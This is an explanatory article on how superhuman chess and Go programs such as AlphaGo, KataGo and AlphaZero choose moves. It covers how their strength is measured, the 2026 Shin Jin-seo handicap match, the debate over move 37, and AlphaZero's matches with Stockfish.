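# Inhuman strengths and blind spots in superhuman chess and Go programs

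## How chess and Go programs choose moves and how their strength is measured

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no hidden information and no luck. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaGo, a program from the London laboratory DeepMind, beat the Go champion Lee Sedol by four games to one in March 2016. Later programs are even stronger. A program is called superhuman if it is expected to beat the strongest human players in ordinary play, but it may still lose to a human. Programs that defeat champions have played excellent moves that experts first took for errors, and they have also made errors that a club player would avoid. Explaining both requires a few rules of Go, an account of how the programs choose moves, and a careful definition of "stronger".

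### The rules of Go that matter here

Go is played on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and stones do not move once placed. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A stone's liberties are the empty points next to it along the lines. A lone stone has four in the middle of the board, three at the edge and two in the corner. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. A player captures an opposing group by filling its last liberty, and the whole group is then removed from the board.

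An eye is an empty point that a group encloses. Suppose a white group has one eye and Black has filled every liberty outside it. Black can then play into the eye, which takes the last liberty and captures the whole group. This doesn't work if the group has two separate eyes. A black stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, because the other eye still gives White a liberty, and Black cannot fill both at once. A group with two eyes is therefore alive for as long as its owner leaves the eyes open. Good players can tell long before the end which groups will get two eyes. This judgment of life and death is a large part of Go skill, and a player who misjudges a big group usually loses the game.

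To even out a difference in strength, the weaker player takes Black and puts two or more handicap stones on the board before White's first move.

### Chess engines

A classical chess engine, such as Deep Blue or the open-source program Stockfish, searches a tree of possible continuations, made up of its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function assigns a number to the position at the end of each line. Deep Blue's engineers wrote this function by hand, using factors such as the pieces on the board and the safety of the kings. Stockfish has used a small neural network for evaluation since 2020. The engine passes the numbers back up the tree, assuming that each side picks what is best for itself, and plays the move with the best guaranteed result.

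Alpha-beta search reaches the same result as a full search with less work. For example, an engine may have found that move A leaves it at least 0.3 of a pawn ahead. If it then finds a reply to move B that puts it a whole pawn behind, B is already worse than A, and the engine drops B without examining the other replies. With 35 legal moves in each position, a typical figure for chess, a search of six moves (three for each side) ends in about 1.8 billion positions. If the engine always tries the best moves first, alpha-beta search needs only about 86,000 of them. Engines never order moves perfectly in practice, but they do it well enough to search very far ahead.

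This approach did not work well for Go. A Go position has about 250 legal moves on average over a whole game, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the number of possible board configurations at 10 to the power of 170. Nobody could write a good evaluation function either. Counting pieces is informative in chess, but all Go stones are alike, and whether twenty of them help or hurt a player depends on whether they will be captured. Decades of work had produced only programs of amateur strength.

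### One step of Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaGo's designers replaced the handwritten judgement with two neural networks. The policy network gives each legal move a probability of being worth playing, and the value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. Three later programs use the same approach: AlphaZero, which DeepMind built to extend the method to chess and the Japanese game shogi; Leela Zero, an open-source program trained by volunteers; and KataGo, an open-source program by the American programmer David Wu. These programs merge the two networks into one with two outputs, but the functions remain distinct, so they can still be described as two networks.

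Monte Carlo tree search connects them. The name comes from older programs, which judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. The AlphaGo of 2016 still mixed the results of fast playouts into its estimates, but AlphaZero dropped them. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes how KataGo's search builds its tree one position at a time. Starting from the position on the board, the program follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. It adds this position to the tree and runs the networks on it to get a probability for each possible next move and an estimated chance of winning. It then uses that estimate to update the running average of every move on the path. Each pass through these steps is called a visit, and the number of visits per move is the usual measure of how much a program searches.

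On the way down the program has to choose a branch at every position. It takes the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Here Q is the estimated chance of winning for the player whose turn it is, averaged over all visits through the move so far. P is the move's prior, the probability the policy network gives it before any search. N is the number of visits to the position where the choice is made, and n is the number of those visits that went to the move in question. The designers set the constant c, and a larger c makes the search spread more widely.

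The first term favours moves that have done well. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy network rates highly and the search has rarely visited, and it shrinks as n grows. Take a position with 100 visits and c = 1.5. Move A has a prior of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.52. Its bonus is 1.5 × 0.60 × 10 / 81, or 0.11, for a total of 0.63. Move B has a prior of 0.05, two visits and an average of 0.50. Its bonus is 0.25 and its total 0.75, so the search visits B next. If the new position has an estimated winning chance of 0.20, B's average drops to 0.40 and its total to 0.59, and the search returns to A.

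A move with a prior of 0.0001 gets a bonus of only 0.0015 in the same position, so the search may not try it for a very long time, however good it is. Google DeepMind gives the same figure, one in ten thousand, for move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, the most famous move by any Go program. When time runs out, programs of this family normally play the move with the most visits rather than the one with the highest average, because an average over two or three visits is unreliable.

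The two designs therefore go wrong in different places. Alpha-beta search discards a line only when the line provably cannot change the result of the search, and its weak point is its evaluation of the positions where the search stops. Monte Carlo tree search relies on learned judgement both to choose which lines to explore and to evaluate the positions it reaches.

### Self-play

The judgement comes from training, mostly on games the program plays against itself. Wu explains the process in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A network plays better with search than without it, because the search checks the network's first guesses against what follows from them. The program therefore uses search to play many games against itself and records them. Training then teaches the policy network to predict the moves the search chose, and the value network to predict who won.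 As the networks improve, so does the search, and the next batch of games is better training material. KataGo had trained this way for more than 15,000 GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day) when Wang and colleagues tested it.

Every turn of a game provides training data about good and bad moves, but each game has only one final result. Wu points out that the part of the network that predicts the winner therefore learns more slowly and from noisier data. Some of KataGo's efficiency comes from shifting effort towards that part. Wu also let the network take in the whole board within a single layer, whereas in AlphaZero's network information could only spread between neighbouring points, layer by layer.

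DeepMind first trained AlphaGo on thousands of games between human experts, then had it play against versions of itself. AlphaZero started with only the rules and learned everything else, including openings and sacrifices, by playing against itself. Its first games were close to random. Nothing in its training favoured human habits, so where it plays as human masters do, it found those moves independently.

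Self-play also removes weaknesses up to a point, since the opponent is always as strong as the program. Wang and colleagues remark that self-play tends to find the exploits that are easy to discover. But it corrects the program only on positions that the program's own games reach or come near.

### How many positions each player examines

*Deep Blue* (2002), by Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, who built the program, reports that it searched an average of 126 million positions a second during the longer searches of the 1997 match. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver and colleagues, 2018) gives 60 million a second for Stockfish and 60,000 for AlphaZero. The Korea JoongAng Daily wrote in July 2026 that KataGo could reportedly evaluate 26,000 variations in 20 seconds. IBM credited Kasparov with up to three positions a second. The Dutch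 psychologist Adriaan de Groot found a lower rate when he had chess masters think aloud, counting dozens of positions over several minutes.

| Player | Positions examined per second |
|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | about 126 million |
| Stockfish, in its 2018 comparison with AlphaZero | about 60 million |
| AlphaZero, playing chess | about 60,000 |
| KataGo, July 2026 | about 1,300 |
| Human chess master | three at most |

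Position counts are not quite comparable, because AlphaZero runs a large network on each position, while Stockfish does very little computation per position. But AlphaZero beat Stockfish while searching a thousandth as many positions, so the quality of its evaluation made up for a great deal of search. KataGo can play with no search at all, by taking the move its policy network rates highest. Wang and colleagues describe its strength without search inconsistently. They call it competitive with top professionals in one place and comparable to a top-100 European player in another, which is a good deal weaker. Either way, it is far stronger than an ordinary club player. Wang and colleagues estimate that with 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans.

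In *go lives*, the American Go teacher Nate Morse tells Lantz that he thinks the world's best human player reads out sequences at least as well as KataGo does, but loses because he judges less accurately which of two resulting positions is better. Morse's impression comes from only three games, but it fits the numbers in the table.

### Ratings and what they assume

Chess players, and many Go players too, measure strength with the Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating R, and the expected score of A against B, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

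E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

Players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 0.5. A 200-point lead gives the higher-rated player an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. After each game, the system raises the rating of a player who scored more than the formula predicted and lowers the rating of a player who scored less.

Rating each player with a single number assumes that strength is transitive, meaning that if A is the favourite against B, and B against C, then A is the favourite against C. Under the formula, leaving draws aside, odds of 3 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 9 to 1 for A over C. Rock-paper-scissors breaks this assumption. If one player always chooses rock, another always paper and a third always scissors, they would end up with equal ratings, and the formula would predict an even contest in every pairing, even though each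 pairing has a certain winner.

The assumption holds well enough for ordinary play between ordinary opponents. Wang and colleagues cite an argument by Czarnecki and colleagues (2020) that games like Go become more transitive as skill increases, which would make the assumption hold better among the strongest players. But Wang and colleagues' own result is evidence against this. They trained an opponent that beats KataGo almost every time and loses to human amateurs. Since KataGo beats those amateurs, no set of Elo ratings can represent all three players correctly. A high rating is evidence of average results against the kind of opponents it was earned against, but it may be weak evidence of results against others.

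### The gap in Go in 2026

If a human always loses to the best Go programs in games without a handicap, the results show that the gap in strength is large but not how large. One can measure the gap by giving the human handicap stones until the games become close.

In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, played three games against KataGo in Seoul with two handicap stones, as part of a series marking the tenth anniversary of AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol. Shin chose the handicap himself. According to 이 (2026), in *2점 깔고 도전합니다”... 신진서 9단이 ‘3억+제네시스’ 걸고 AI 카타고와 벌이는 세기의 대결*, he explained that beating a program in an even game was now impossible, that three stones would probably favour him, and that two seemed worth a try.

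A two-stone handicap gives Black only one extra move, because Black moves first in an even game anyway. White normally receives about 7.5 points, the komi, to make up for moving second, but here KataGo received half a point. Morse counts the extra move and the reduced komi as an advantage of one and a half moves, or roughly 18 to 18.5 points at the start of the game. That estimate is reasonable, since *Standard Go Positions with AI Evaluations*, a collection of program evaluations by psygo, gives 12 to 15 points for each additional stone, or 18 to 22 for one and a half. The broadcasts showed Shin starting 18.5 points ahead, with a 99 per cent chance of winning.

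International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* reports that Shin had five hours for each game, followed by 30 seconds per move. KataGo had no overall limit but had to play each move within 20 seconds. The article reports that Shin resigned the first game after 245 moves on 17 July. He won the second by 4.5 points after 290 moves on 19 July, and the third by 11.5 points after 221 moves on 21 July.

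The 99 per cent may be unreliable as a forecast for a human, because it estimates what would happen if a player of KataGo's strength took over Black's stones. In the first game, according to 세계일보's *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, it began to fall at move 70, and KataGo was ahead by move 102. In the second game, Shin limited the scope for complications early by playing a memorised 53-move corner sequence that settled about a quarter of the board, but his estimated chance of winning still fell to 89 per cent during a fight in the centre. It stayed above 95 per cent throughout only in the third game.

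Some outlets, including International Business Times and the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), left the handicap out of their headlines, although both of these mentioned the stones in the article. The Seoul daily 경향신문 put the two stones in its headline, *인간 승리···신진서, AI 카타고에 두 점 접바둑 1패 후 2승 ‘역전 우승’*. The omission matters because Shin did not beat KataGo on even terms and had said beforehand that he could not. He gave back 14 points of a lead of about 18.5 in the second game and 7 in the third. These point losses don't show how an even game would have gone, because he gave up some of the points on purpose to keep the position simple.

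Shin was more cautious than the headlines about his result, which he did not think compared with the one game Lee Sedol won from AlphaGo without a handicap. The Korea Times quoted him in translation as saying "I still can't say with confidence that I can consistently beat KataGo", even with two stones. A player with a 30 per cent chance of winning each game wins at least two out of three about one time in five, so Shin could still be the clear underdog at this handicap despite his score.

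With a 10 per cent chance of winning each game, the same result would occur in only about one series in 36, and the earlier record suggested a chance of roughly 10 per cent. Morse estimates that professionals won about that share of casual two-stone games against FineArt, a Chinese program, at one minute a move. 세계일보 reported that KataGo had won practically all its two-stone practice games against professionals, and that some professionals had lost to it with four stones. Shin had never beaten a program of similar strength in practice with two stones, according to International Business Times' *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*. A small forum tally by xela (2026), in *Code Name*, is consistent with these accounts. In fast games in April 2026, unnamed professionals lost to a program once on time with three stones, and won only one game out of three with five.

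Five hours of thinking time must account for part of the difference. The conditions also held KataGo back. 羊城晚报 reported that it had to stop computing while Shin was thinking, and it ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, a consumer model from 2020. KataGo also has a handicap mode, developed by training a version with more search against one with less, so that it learns to set problems for a weaker opponent. Morse says that the organisers had turned some of these features down and may turn them up again for a rematch. The gap between the best human and the best program at full strength is therefore probably somewhat more than two stones, though three games are too few to be sure. Shin won his two games by playing ordinary Go very well. According to Morse, he did not use the cyclic attack, with which amateurs have beaten KataGo without handicap stones.

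## Move 37 and how a program arrives at moves people would not play

Move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo and Lee Sedol, played in Seoul on 10 March 2016, has become the standard example of a program going beyond human knowledge. DeepMind published enough about AlphaGo to explain how a search can arrive at a move with a prior probability of only one in ten thousand. The evidence that the move was exceptionally good is weaker than its reputation suggests.

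### A shoulder hit on the fifth line

AlphaGo had Black, so move 37 was its nineteenth stone. SMARTmania's *Před ChatGPT byl AlphaGo*, a Czech anniversary article, places it towards the end of the first hour. Aja Huang, the DeepMind programmer who placed AlphaGo's stones on the board, put this one diagonally next to a white stone, on the side facing the centre, a move called a shoulder hit. The Seoul daily Kyunghyang Shinmun describes the shoulder hit as a way to hold an opponent's position down before it grows.

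A shoulder hit tends to give the opponent territory. The opponent usually answers by extending underneath the new stone, and each stone in the resulting row secures the points between itself and the edge. A row secures two points per stone on the third line and three on the fourth. *Insightful artificial intelligence* (Halina, 2021) cites a proverb Go players learn, that low moves, on the third line, are for territory and high moves, on the fourth, are for influence. AlphaGo played on the fifth line, which invited White to build a row on the fourth. In an interview reproduced in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), AlphaGo's lead researcher, David Silver, explains that players learn from a very young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line.

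In *what was so great about move 37*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one viewer says that Michael Redmond, an American professional commentating in English, put the stone on his demonstration board and then moved it to another point because he took it for an input error. Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo* reports that one of the commentators said "I think we're seeing an original move" while checking the screens for a mistake. The researcher Marc Lanctot was watching with other staff in DeepMind's London office when the colleague explaining the game stopped mid-commentary. The staff spent the next hour or two trying to work out what AlphaGo's plan might be.

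Fan Hui, the European champion whom AlphaGo had beaten in October 2015, was by then helping DeepMind test the program. According to the later retelling in *Neuron Makers*, he said that move 37 was not a human move and called it beautiful. Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026), or 15 according to *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable* (Bailey, 2017). Lee lost the game.

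### What the one-in-ten-thousand figure measures

DeepMind's engineers found a probability of about one in ten thousand for the move in the program's output. Fan Hui gives the clearest explanation of this figure, writing for Google Arts & Culture that it was the chance, by AlphaGo's calculations, that a human player would select the move. Other accounts vary. Google DeepMind writes of the move's chance "of being used", which a reader could take for the chance that AlphaGo would play it. SMARTmania says that one person in ten thousand would think of the move. *Leveling the Playing Field* (2019), a paper on comparing programs with human players, gives the probability as one in ten million.

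The figure is therefore a program's prediction of how people would play, not the result of a survey. It does not measure how good the move is or how likely AlphaGo was to choose it, because AlphaGo's choice depended on the search.

The one-in-10,000 prediction must come from a network trained on human games, since the probabilities of a network trained by self-play would describe the program's own preferences. Dean, who teaches AlphaGo in her course at Cornell, attributes the prediction to such a network. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) report in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* that DeepMind trained it on about 28 million positions from games on the online server KGS between players ranked 6 to 9 dan, the server's top grades. On positions it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57 per cent of the time. The prediction therefore describes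 strong online players, not necessarily professionals. It is also only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Success at predicting the most likely move doesn't show that the network is accurate about very unlikely ones, and no one can check a probability of 0.0001 against a single position. With 36 stones on the board, there were about 325 empty points, so someone placing a stone at random would have chosen move 37 some 30 times as often as the network expected a strong player to.

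It is a little less certain whether the same network supplied the search prior, though it did in the version that beat Fan Hui. DeepMind also had a second policy network, which started as a copy of the imitation network and improved through self-play until it won more than 80 per cent of games against the original. Yet AlphaGo played better with priors from the weaker imitation network. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a range of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. They used the stronger network to generate games for training the value network.

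Their paper appeared before the Seoul match, and DeepMind kept training the program in between. Halina, describing the version Lee faced, mentions one policy network, which DeepMind first trained on human games and then refined by self-play. Dean distinguishes two networks and says the imitation network suggested moves to the search in Seoul too. Dean's account matches the published design and explains how the engineers could get the probability that a human would play the move. If she is right, the low estimate for human players and the low prior were very probably the same output.

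AlphaGo rescaled the network's output with a softmax temperature of 0.67 before the search used it. As the term is usually defined, a temperature below 1 shifts probability from unlikely moves to likely ones. At 0.67, a probability of 0.0001 would shrink to a few millionths. DeepMind's accounts of the match give the 0.0001 figure without mentioning the rescaling, so the prior the search used may have been lower.

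### How the search can promote an improbable move

AlphaGo used the selection rule Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n), with c = 5. Its values ran from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, so 0 stands for an even chance and a difference of 0.02 for one percentage point of winning chance. For an untried move, n is 0. With a prior of 0.0001, the exploration bonus after 1,600 visits to the position is

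5 × 0.0001 × √1,600 = 0.02

and after 100,000 visits it is

5 × 0.0001 × √100,000 = 0.158

The bonus has grown from one percentage point of winning chance to almost eight.

Whether that is enough depends on the other moves' totals. Suppose the favourite, move A, has a prior of 0.40, takes 60 per cent of the visits and averages 0.06, a 53 per cent chance of winning. Move B is untried, and its Q starts at 0. After 1,600 visits, A's total is 0.06 plus a bonus of 0.083, or about 0.14, and B's is 0.02, so the search does not try B. As the search continues, A's bonus shrinks and B's grows. B's total overtakes A's after about 26,000 visits, when both are roughly 0.08, and B gets its first visit.

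If the program evaluates the position after B at −0.10, the search abandons B for a long time. If it evaluates the position at 0.16, a 58 per cent chance of winning, B's total is 0.20 even though its bonus has halved, and the search returns to B at once. By the hundredth visit B's bonus is negligible, but its average of 0.16 is still higher than A's total. If that average holds up as the search examines White's best replies, B receives nearly all further visits and overtakes A after about 42,000 visits in total. AlphaGo then plays B. The program was also designed to extend the search when the move with the best average was not the one with the most visits, as happens here before B overtakes A.

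So a low prior delays a move without excluding it. The single-machine AlphaGo ran 40 search threads, and Silver and colleagues report about 1,000 playouts a second per thread from an empty board, so the search could reach 42,000 visits in a few seconds. But the delay grows steeply as the prior falls, because the bonus rises only with the square root of N. With a prior of 0.00001, B would be delayed until about 1.6 million visits.

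The search also needs a value network that can recognise a good position after an unlikely move. DeepMind's training method probably helped. For each training example, the imitation network played the first part of a game, the program made one move completely at random, and the stronger policy network played on to the end. DeepMind kept only the position immediately after the random move, together with the game's result. The value network of the Fan Hui version learned from 30 million such positions. Its training data therefore included an enormous number of positions reached by a move no human would choose, and it learned which of them led to wins anyway.

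Bailey reasons from the same paper that move 37 must have had a very high value to overcome its prior. He argues that this value must have come from the value network, because the fast playouts, the other half of AlphaGo's evaluation, followed a policy trained on human games. But the arithmetic above shows that, given enough visits, B only needs to be better than A. The playouts could also have favoured the move, since they estimate who wins from the resulting position, and a person who would never have played the move may still win after it. Bailey is right that the move was not inevitable. A differently trained copy of AlphaGo might have valued the position lower, and the search is not guaranteed to visit every legal move before time runs out.

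### How good the move was

Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, has for years called move 37 decisive. In his anniversary essay, *From games to biology and beyond* (2026), he writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and he credits the program with incredible foresight.

David Wu, who signs himself as KataGo's main developer, reports in the LessWrong discussion that in later, stronger programs, the evaluation of the position barely changes through move 37 and the two or three moves after it. He says Lee's reply was fine and both players had other moves that were about equally good. Another participant calls move 37 very good but not the best available, and says KataGo rates Lee's reply as the best.

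The evaluation already assumes good play by both sides, so even the best move leaves it unchanged, and only mistakes shift it. An unchanged evaluation is therefore weaker evidence against move 37 than it may seem. A better reason not to call the move decisive is that AlphaGo could have played elsewhere and stood just as well. Lee's answer to move 37 also did not lose him the game.

The hundred-move story is also vulnerable to hindsight bias. A stone near the middle of the board has many chances to become useful over a hundred moves. Someone looking back from a won game will find a stone that turned out to be well placed, and they will check the most famous one first. AlphaGo's value network estimates how often positions of a certain kind lead to wins. It does not predict a particular fight on move 130. Wu's account still allows for statistical foresight. He says that the variations after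 move 37 are not complicated, and that the hard part is judging whether the resulting shapes will be worth having over the next 50 to 100 moves. In his view, neither people nor programs can settle that by calculation alone.

The evidence for these doubts is thin in one respect, because both writers were posting comments and neither published the engine's output. Wu describes himself as an amateur player of expert strength, short of master, so he relies on the programs' judgment. KataGo can be wrong, but anyone can download it and repeat the check, and Wu says modern programs are best at judging quiet positions with many plausible moves. His account deserves more weight than an anniversary essay by the company that built AlphaGo.

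Move 37 also took time to become the most famous move of the match. The London Review of Books (August 2016) described Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, the only game he won, as probably the most talked-about move in the history of Go.

The 0.0001 measures only how surprising move 37 was. In most positions dozens or hundreds of legal moves are just as improbable, and nearly all of them are terrible. Hassabis makes this point for Google Arts & Culture, where he says that anyone can be original on a Go board by playing at random. Move 37 was extremely surprising and also good. That was enough to show that the experts' sense of what a strong player may do was too narrow, whether or not it was the best move on the board or the one that won the game.

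### Openings learned without human games

AlphaGo's priors came from human play, so its search tended to look at human moves first. Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match* notes that the program's play often looked human before it became the engine people later imagined. In 2017 DeepMind trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without any human games. It beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0.

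Silver describes in the interview how AlphaGo Zero's openings developed over 40 days of training. Human players learn joseki, standard corner sequences that players have refined over centuries and that give both sides a fair result. Silver says that AlphaGo Zero found all the joseki humans played, though he presumably means the common ones, as there are thousands. With further training, it replaced some of them with sequences of its own. His example is a joseki involving the knight's move pincer, in which a player attacks an opponent's approaching stone from the side away from the corner.

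This is better evidence about human knowledge than a single move. The same training process reached much of human opening theory and then went past it, so that theory was evidently more than an accident of tradition, but it could still be improved.

The best-known departure from human practice is the early 3-3 invasion. When an opponent holds a corner with a single stone where the fourth lines cross, a player can invade beneath it, where the third lines cross. The invader takes the corner's territory, and the opponent gets a solid wall facing the centre. Professionals used to save this invasion for later in the game, when the wall has less open board to influence. Halina lists it among the moves that AlphaGo favoured against the habits of the time. She also notes that AlphaGo often left a joseki (an established corner sequence) a move or more early to play elsewhere, and that it crawled repeatedly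 along the second line, which a proverb calls the route to defeat.

The differences in value are small. Wu writes that minor opening advantages matter between top programs, but that in games between humans, later gains and losses far outweigh them.

Self-play also changes how a program comes to consider an unusual move. AlphaGo's imitation network stayed fixed during and between games, so the search had to overcome the same human prior every time. In AlphaGo Zero and KataGo, the prior changes with training. If a move with a tiny prior does well and collects a tenth of the visits, training pushes its prior towards 0.1 in similar positions, and the search tries it almost immediately in the next round of games. DeepMind also added random noise to the priors during self-play, which gave neglected moves an occasional visit and a chance to start this process.

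According to Wu, a recent KataGo network gives Move 37 a prior of about 25 per cent before any search. The move is one of the obvious candidates for KataGo, although the imitation network gave a strong player only a one in ten thousand chance of playing it. Wu says that calculation never finds this kind of move, because there are no critical tactics to solve. Many commentators had assumed that deep search found it, since they tended to think of programs as calculating machines. In Wu's account, modern networks propose many such moves directly, and the search mainly discards those that fail tactically. AlphaGo needed its search to overcome a human prior, which KataGo does not have.

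Halina suggests that people missed these moves in 3,000 years of play because of what psychologists call functional fixedness, the difficulty of seeing a new use for a familiar object. In the classic experiment, people had to attach a candle to a wall with a box of tacks, and few thought of emptying the box and pinning it up as a shelf. Proverbs and joseki make Go learnable, but on Halina's account they also produce this fixedness. A player who has long believed that the second line loses, and whose teachers all agree, is unlikely to test it.

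Poker offers a parallel. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues also reproduce, Noam Brown, who led the work on the program Libratus, recalls that it beat top professionals in 2017 with bets many times the size of the pot. Good players had ignored such bets for years because they associated them with bad players. Redmond's moving the stone to where it "belonged" fits this explanation well, though neither case tests it.

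### The dispute over creativity

Move 37 changed Lee's view that AlphaGo was merely a machine that calculated probabilities. Google DeepMind quotes him as saying, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative." Halina quotes a later remark in which he said AlphaGo had shown that some moves people thought creative were conventional. Silver also calls the program creative and attributes its creativity to its training. During self-play, the program repeatedly tries variations and keeps the ones that work, and millions of these tiny discoveries add up to ideas that no human had.

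In March 2026, Hassabis called move 37 a creative spark and a glimpse of what AI could do. But he wrote that true invention would require more than finding a new strategy within an existing game, as AlphaGo had done. A truly creative system would have to invent a game as deep and elegant as Go.

Halina's analysis is the most careful, because she separates the product from the process. The philosopher Margaret Boden defines a creative idea as one that is new, surprising and valuable, and AlphaGo's play meets that definition. To assess the process, Halina draws on animal research. The first time some ravens see meat hanging from a perch on a long string, they pull up a loop, hold it down with a foot and repeat until they reach the food. Researchers who call this insight usually mean that the animal tries out actions mentally before acting, and that it understands general properties of the world,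 such as how strings behave, which it can apply to a new problem.

Halina credits AlphaGo with the ability to evaluate moves in simulation before committing to one, which it did through tree search, but not with the ability to adapt to new rules. AlphaGo knew only standard 19 by 19 Go with a komi of 7.5 points. Tibetan Go gives extra points for occupying all four corners, a rule that a human player can adapt to in a minute but AlphaGo could not. Halina concludes that AlphaGo lacked the kind of insight animals have but still achieved what Boden calls transformational creativity, which changes the space in which people think about a problem.

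Her case against general understanding has held up, although some of the particular limits have not. For instance, KataGo played Shin Jin-seo with a komi of half a point, but its training had covered such games, so it did not have to work out an unfamiliar rule on the spot. Her case for mental simulation is harder to extend to newer programs. If KataGo's policy network rates move 37 at 25 per cent with no search, a program could play the move without simulating anything, and that process would meet neither of her two conditions. Mental simulation may explain how AlphaGo found the move, but we cannot infer it from the move alone.

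Dean agrees with a DeepMind engineer who called AlphaGo a very simple program, by which she means that it combined existing methods of imitation, self-play and search at a very large scale. That description contradicts Lee's only if a creative process must be mysterious. Bailey is happy to call the move creative if creativity can consist of sampling from probability distributions. She adds that, with so many possible positions, it would have been stranger if millions of self-play games had turned up only moves people already knew.

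The disagreement is therefore mostly about what "creative" means, since nobody in it disputes how AlphaGo worked. The quality of the move does matter to Boden's third condition, value. Move 37 is a weaker example of value than its fame suggests, because other moves were about as good. The openings are a stronger example because they recur from game to game, so their worth doesn't depend on the result of a single game, and professionals have since adopted many of them.

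## Chess play and solved endgames that experts struggle to explain

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that AlphaZero, which was trained by self-play like AlphaGo Zero, had beaten Stockfish at chess without losing a game. Many players thought its play was different from any earlier engine's. Unlike 19 by 19 Go, chess also has computer proofs of the correct result for every position with up to seven pieces. Some of the proven moves puzzle grandmasters more than anything AlphaZero has played.

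### Two matches against Stockfish

AlphaZero won 28 games of its 2017 match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. chess24 lists the main complaints about the conditions: Stockfish had too little hash memory, where an engine stores results for positions it has already examined, it ran on an unusual number of processor cores, and it had to spend one minute on every move, so it could not save time for difficult positions. According to *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest", pointing out that Stockfish needs a book of prepared openings to play its best. He still thought AlphaZero would have won, but by a smaller margin.

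DeepMind played a longer match in early 2018, and Silver and colleagues published the result in *Science* that December. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games against Stockfish, lost 6 and drew 839. Each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. DeepMind used the version of Stockfish that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) and ran it on 44 cores, as in the championship. AlphaZero used 44 cores and four of Google's chips for neural networks. In further matches, it beat a newer version of Stockfish, and it beat the championship version with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that Stockfish won a substantial number of games as White when it had an opening book, but still lost the match. AlphaZero lost some of those games because DeepMind had added randomness to its openings to avoid repeating games.

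AlphaZero scored 64 per cent in the first match and 57.45 per cent in the second, counting draws as half. These scores correspond to leads of about 100 and 52 Elo points. According to a reader's comment under Friedel's *How God plays chess* (2018), Kai Laskos played Stockfish against itself, once with a suitable amount of hash memory and once with the amount from the 2017 match, and found a gap of 43 points. That may explain much of the difference between the two leads, although a reader's comment is weak evidence and longer thinking times also tend to produce more draws. The critics of the first match were probably right that its conditions inflated AlphaZero's margin, but Stockfish probably would not have won under better ones.

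AlphaZero and Stockfish still ran on different kinds of hardware, which nobody can compare exactly, and DeepMind never released AlphaZero for others to test. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that volunteers built from the published method, provided better confirmation when it beat Stockfish in a TCEC final in 2019.

### A game won from two pawns down

Chess players usually count a pawn as 1 point, a knight or bishop as 3, a rook as 5 and a queen as 9, and call the total a side's material. A sacrifice gives up material for some other advantage. Most sacrifices in human games lead to an attack or win the material back within a few moves, but AlphaZero's often took much longer to do either.

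*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), DeepMind's first paper on AlphaZero, includes a good example from the disputed match. AlphaZero, playing White, offered a pawn on move 7 and was two pawns behind by move 15.

On move 17, AlphaZero advanced its rook's pawn from h2 to h4. Stockfish replied by moving its own from h7 to h6, where it could no longer capture a piece that landed on g6. Six moves later, Stockfish also advanced the pawn on f7, the only other pawn guarding g6, to drive back one of AlphaZero's bishops. On move 27, the other bishop reached g6, two squares in front of the black king, where no black pawn could ever attack it. By then AlphaZero's pieces had attacked the black queen three times in six moves, and the queen had retreated to the square beside its king.

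AlphaZero did not hurry to recover the pawns, and captured nothing between moves 28 and 34. On move 34, the bishop that Stockfish had driven back returned to c1, its starting square. Then a white rook broke into Black's position. AlphaZero took one pawn back on move 36 and the other on move 38, and the players exchanged queens. Each side now had two rooks, five pawns and a bishop or a knight, but White had a rook deep in Black's half and Black's knight stood on the edge of the board. White's rook pawn reached g5 by capturing, then advanced to g6, where it took away two of the black king's escape squares. AlphaZero won two more pawns, and Stockfish lost on move 70.

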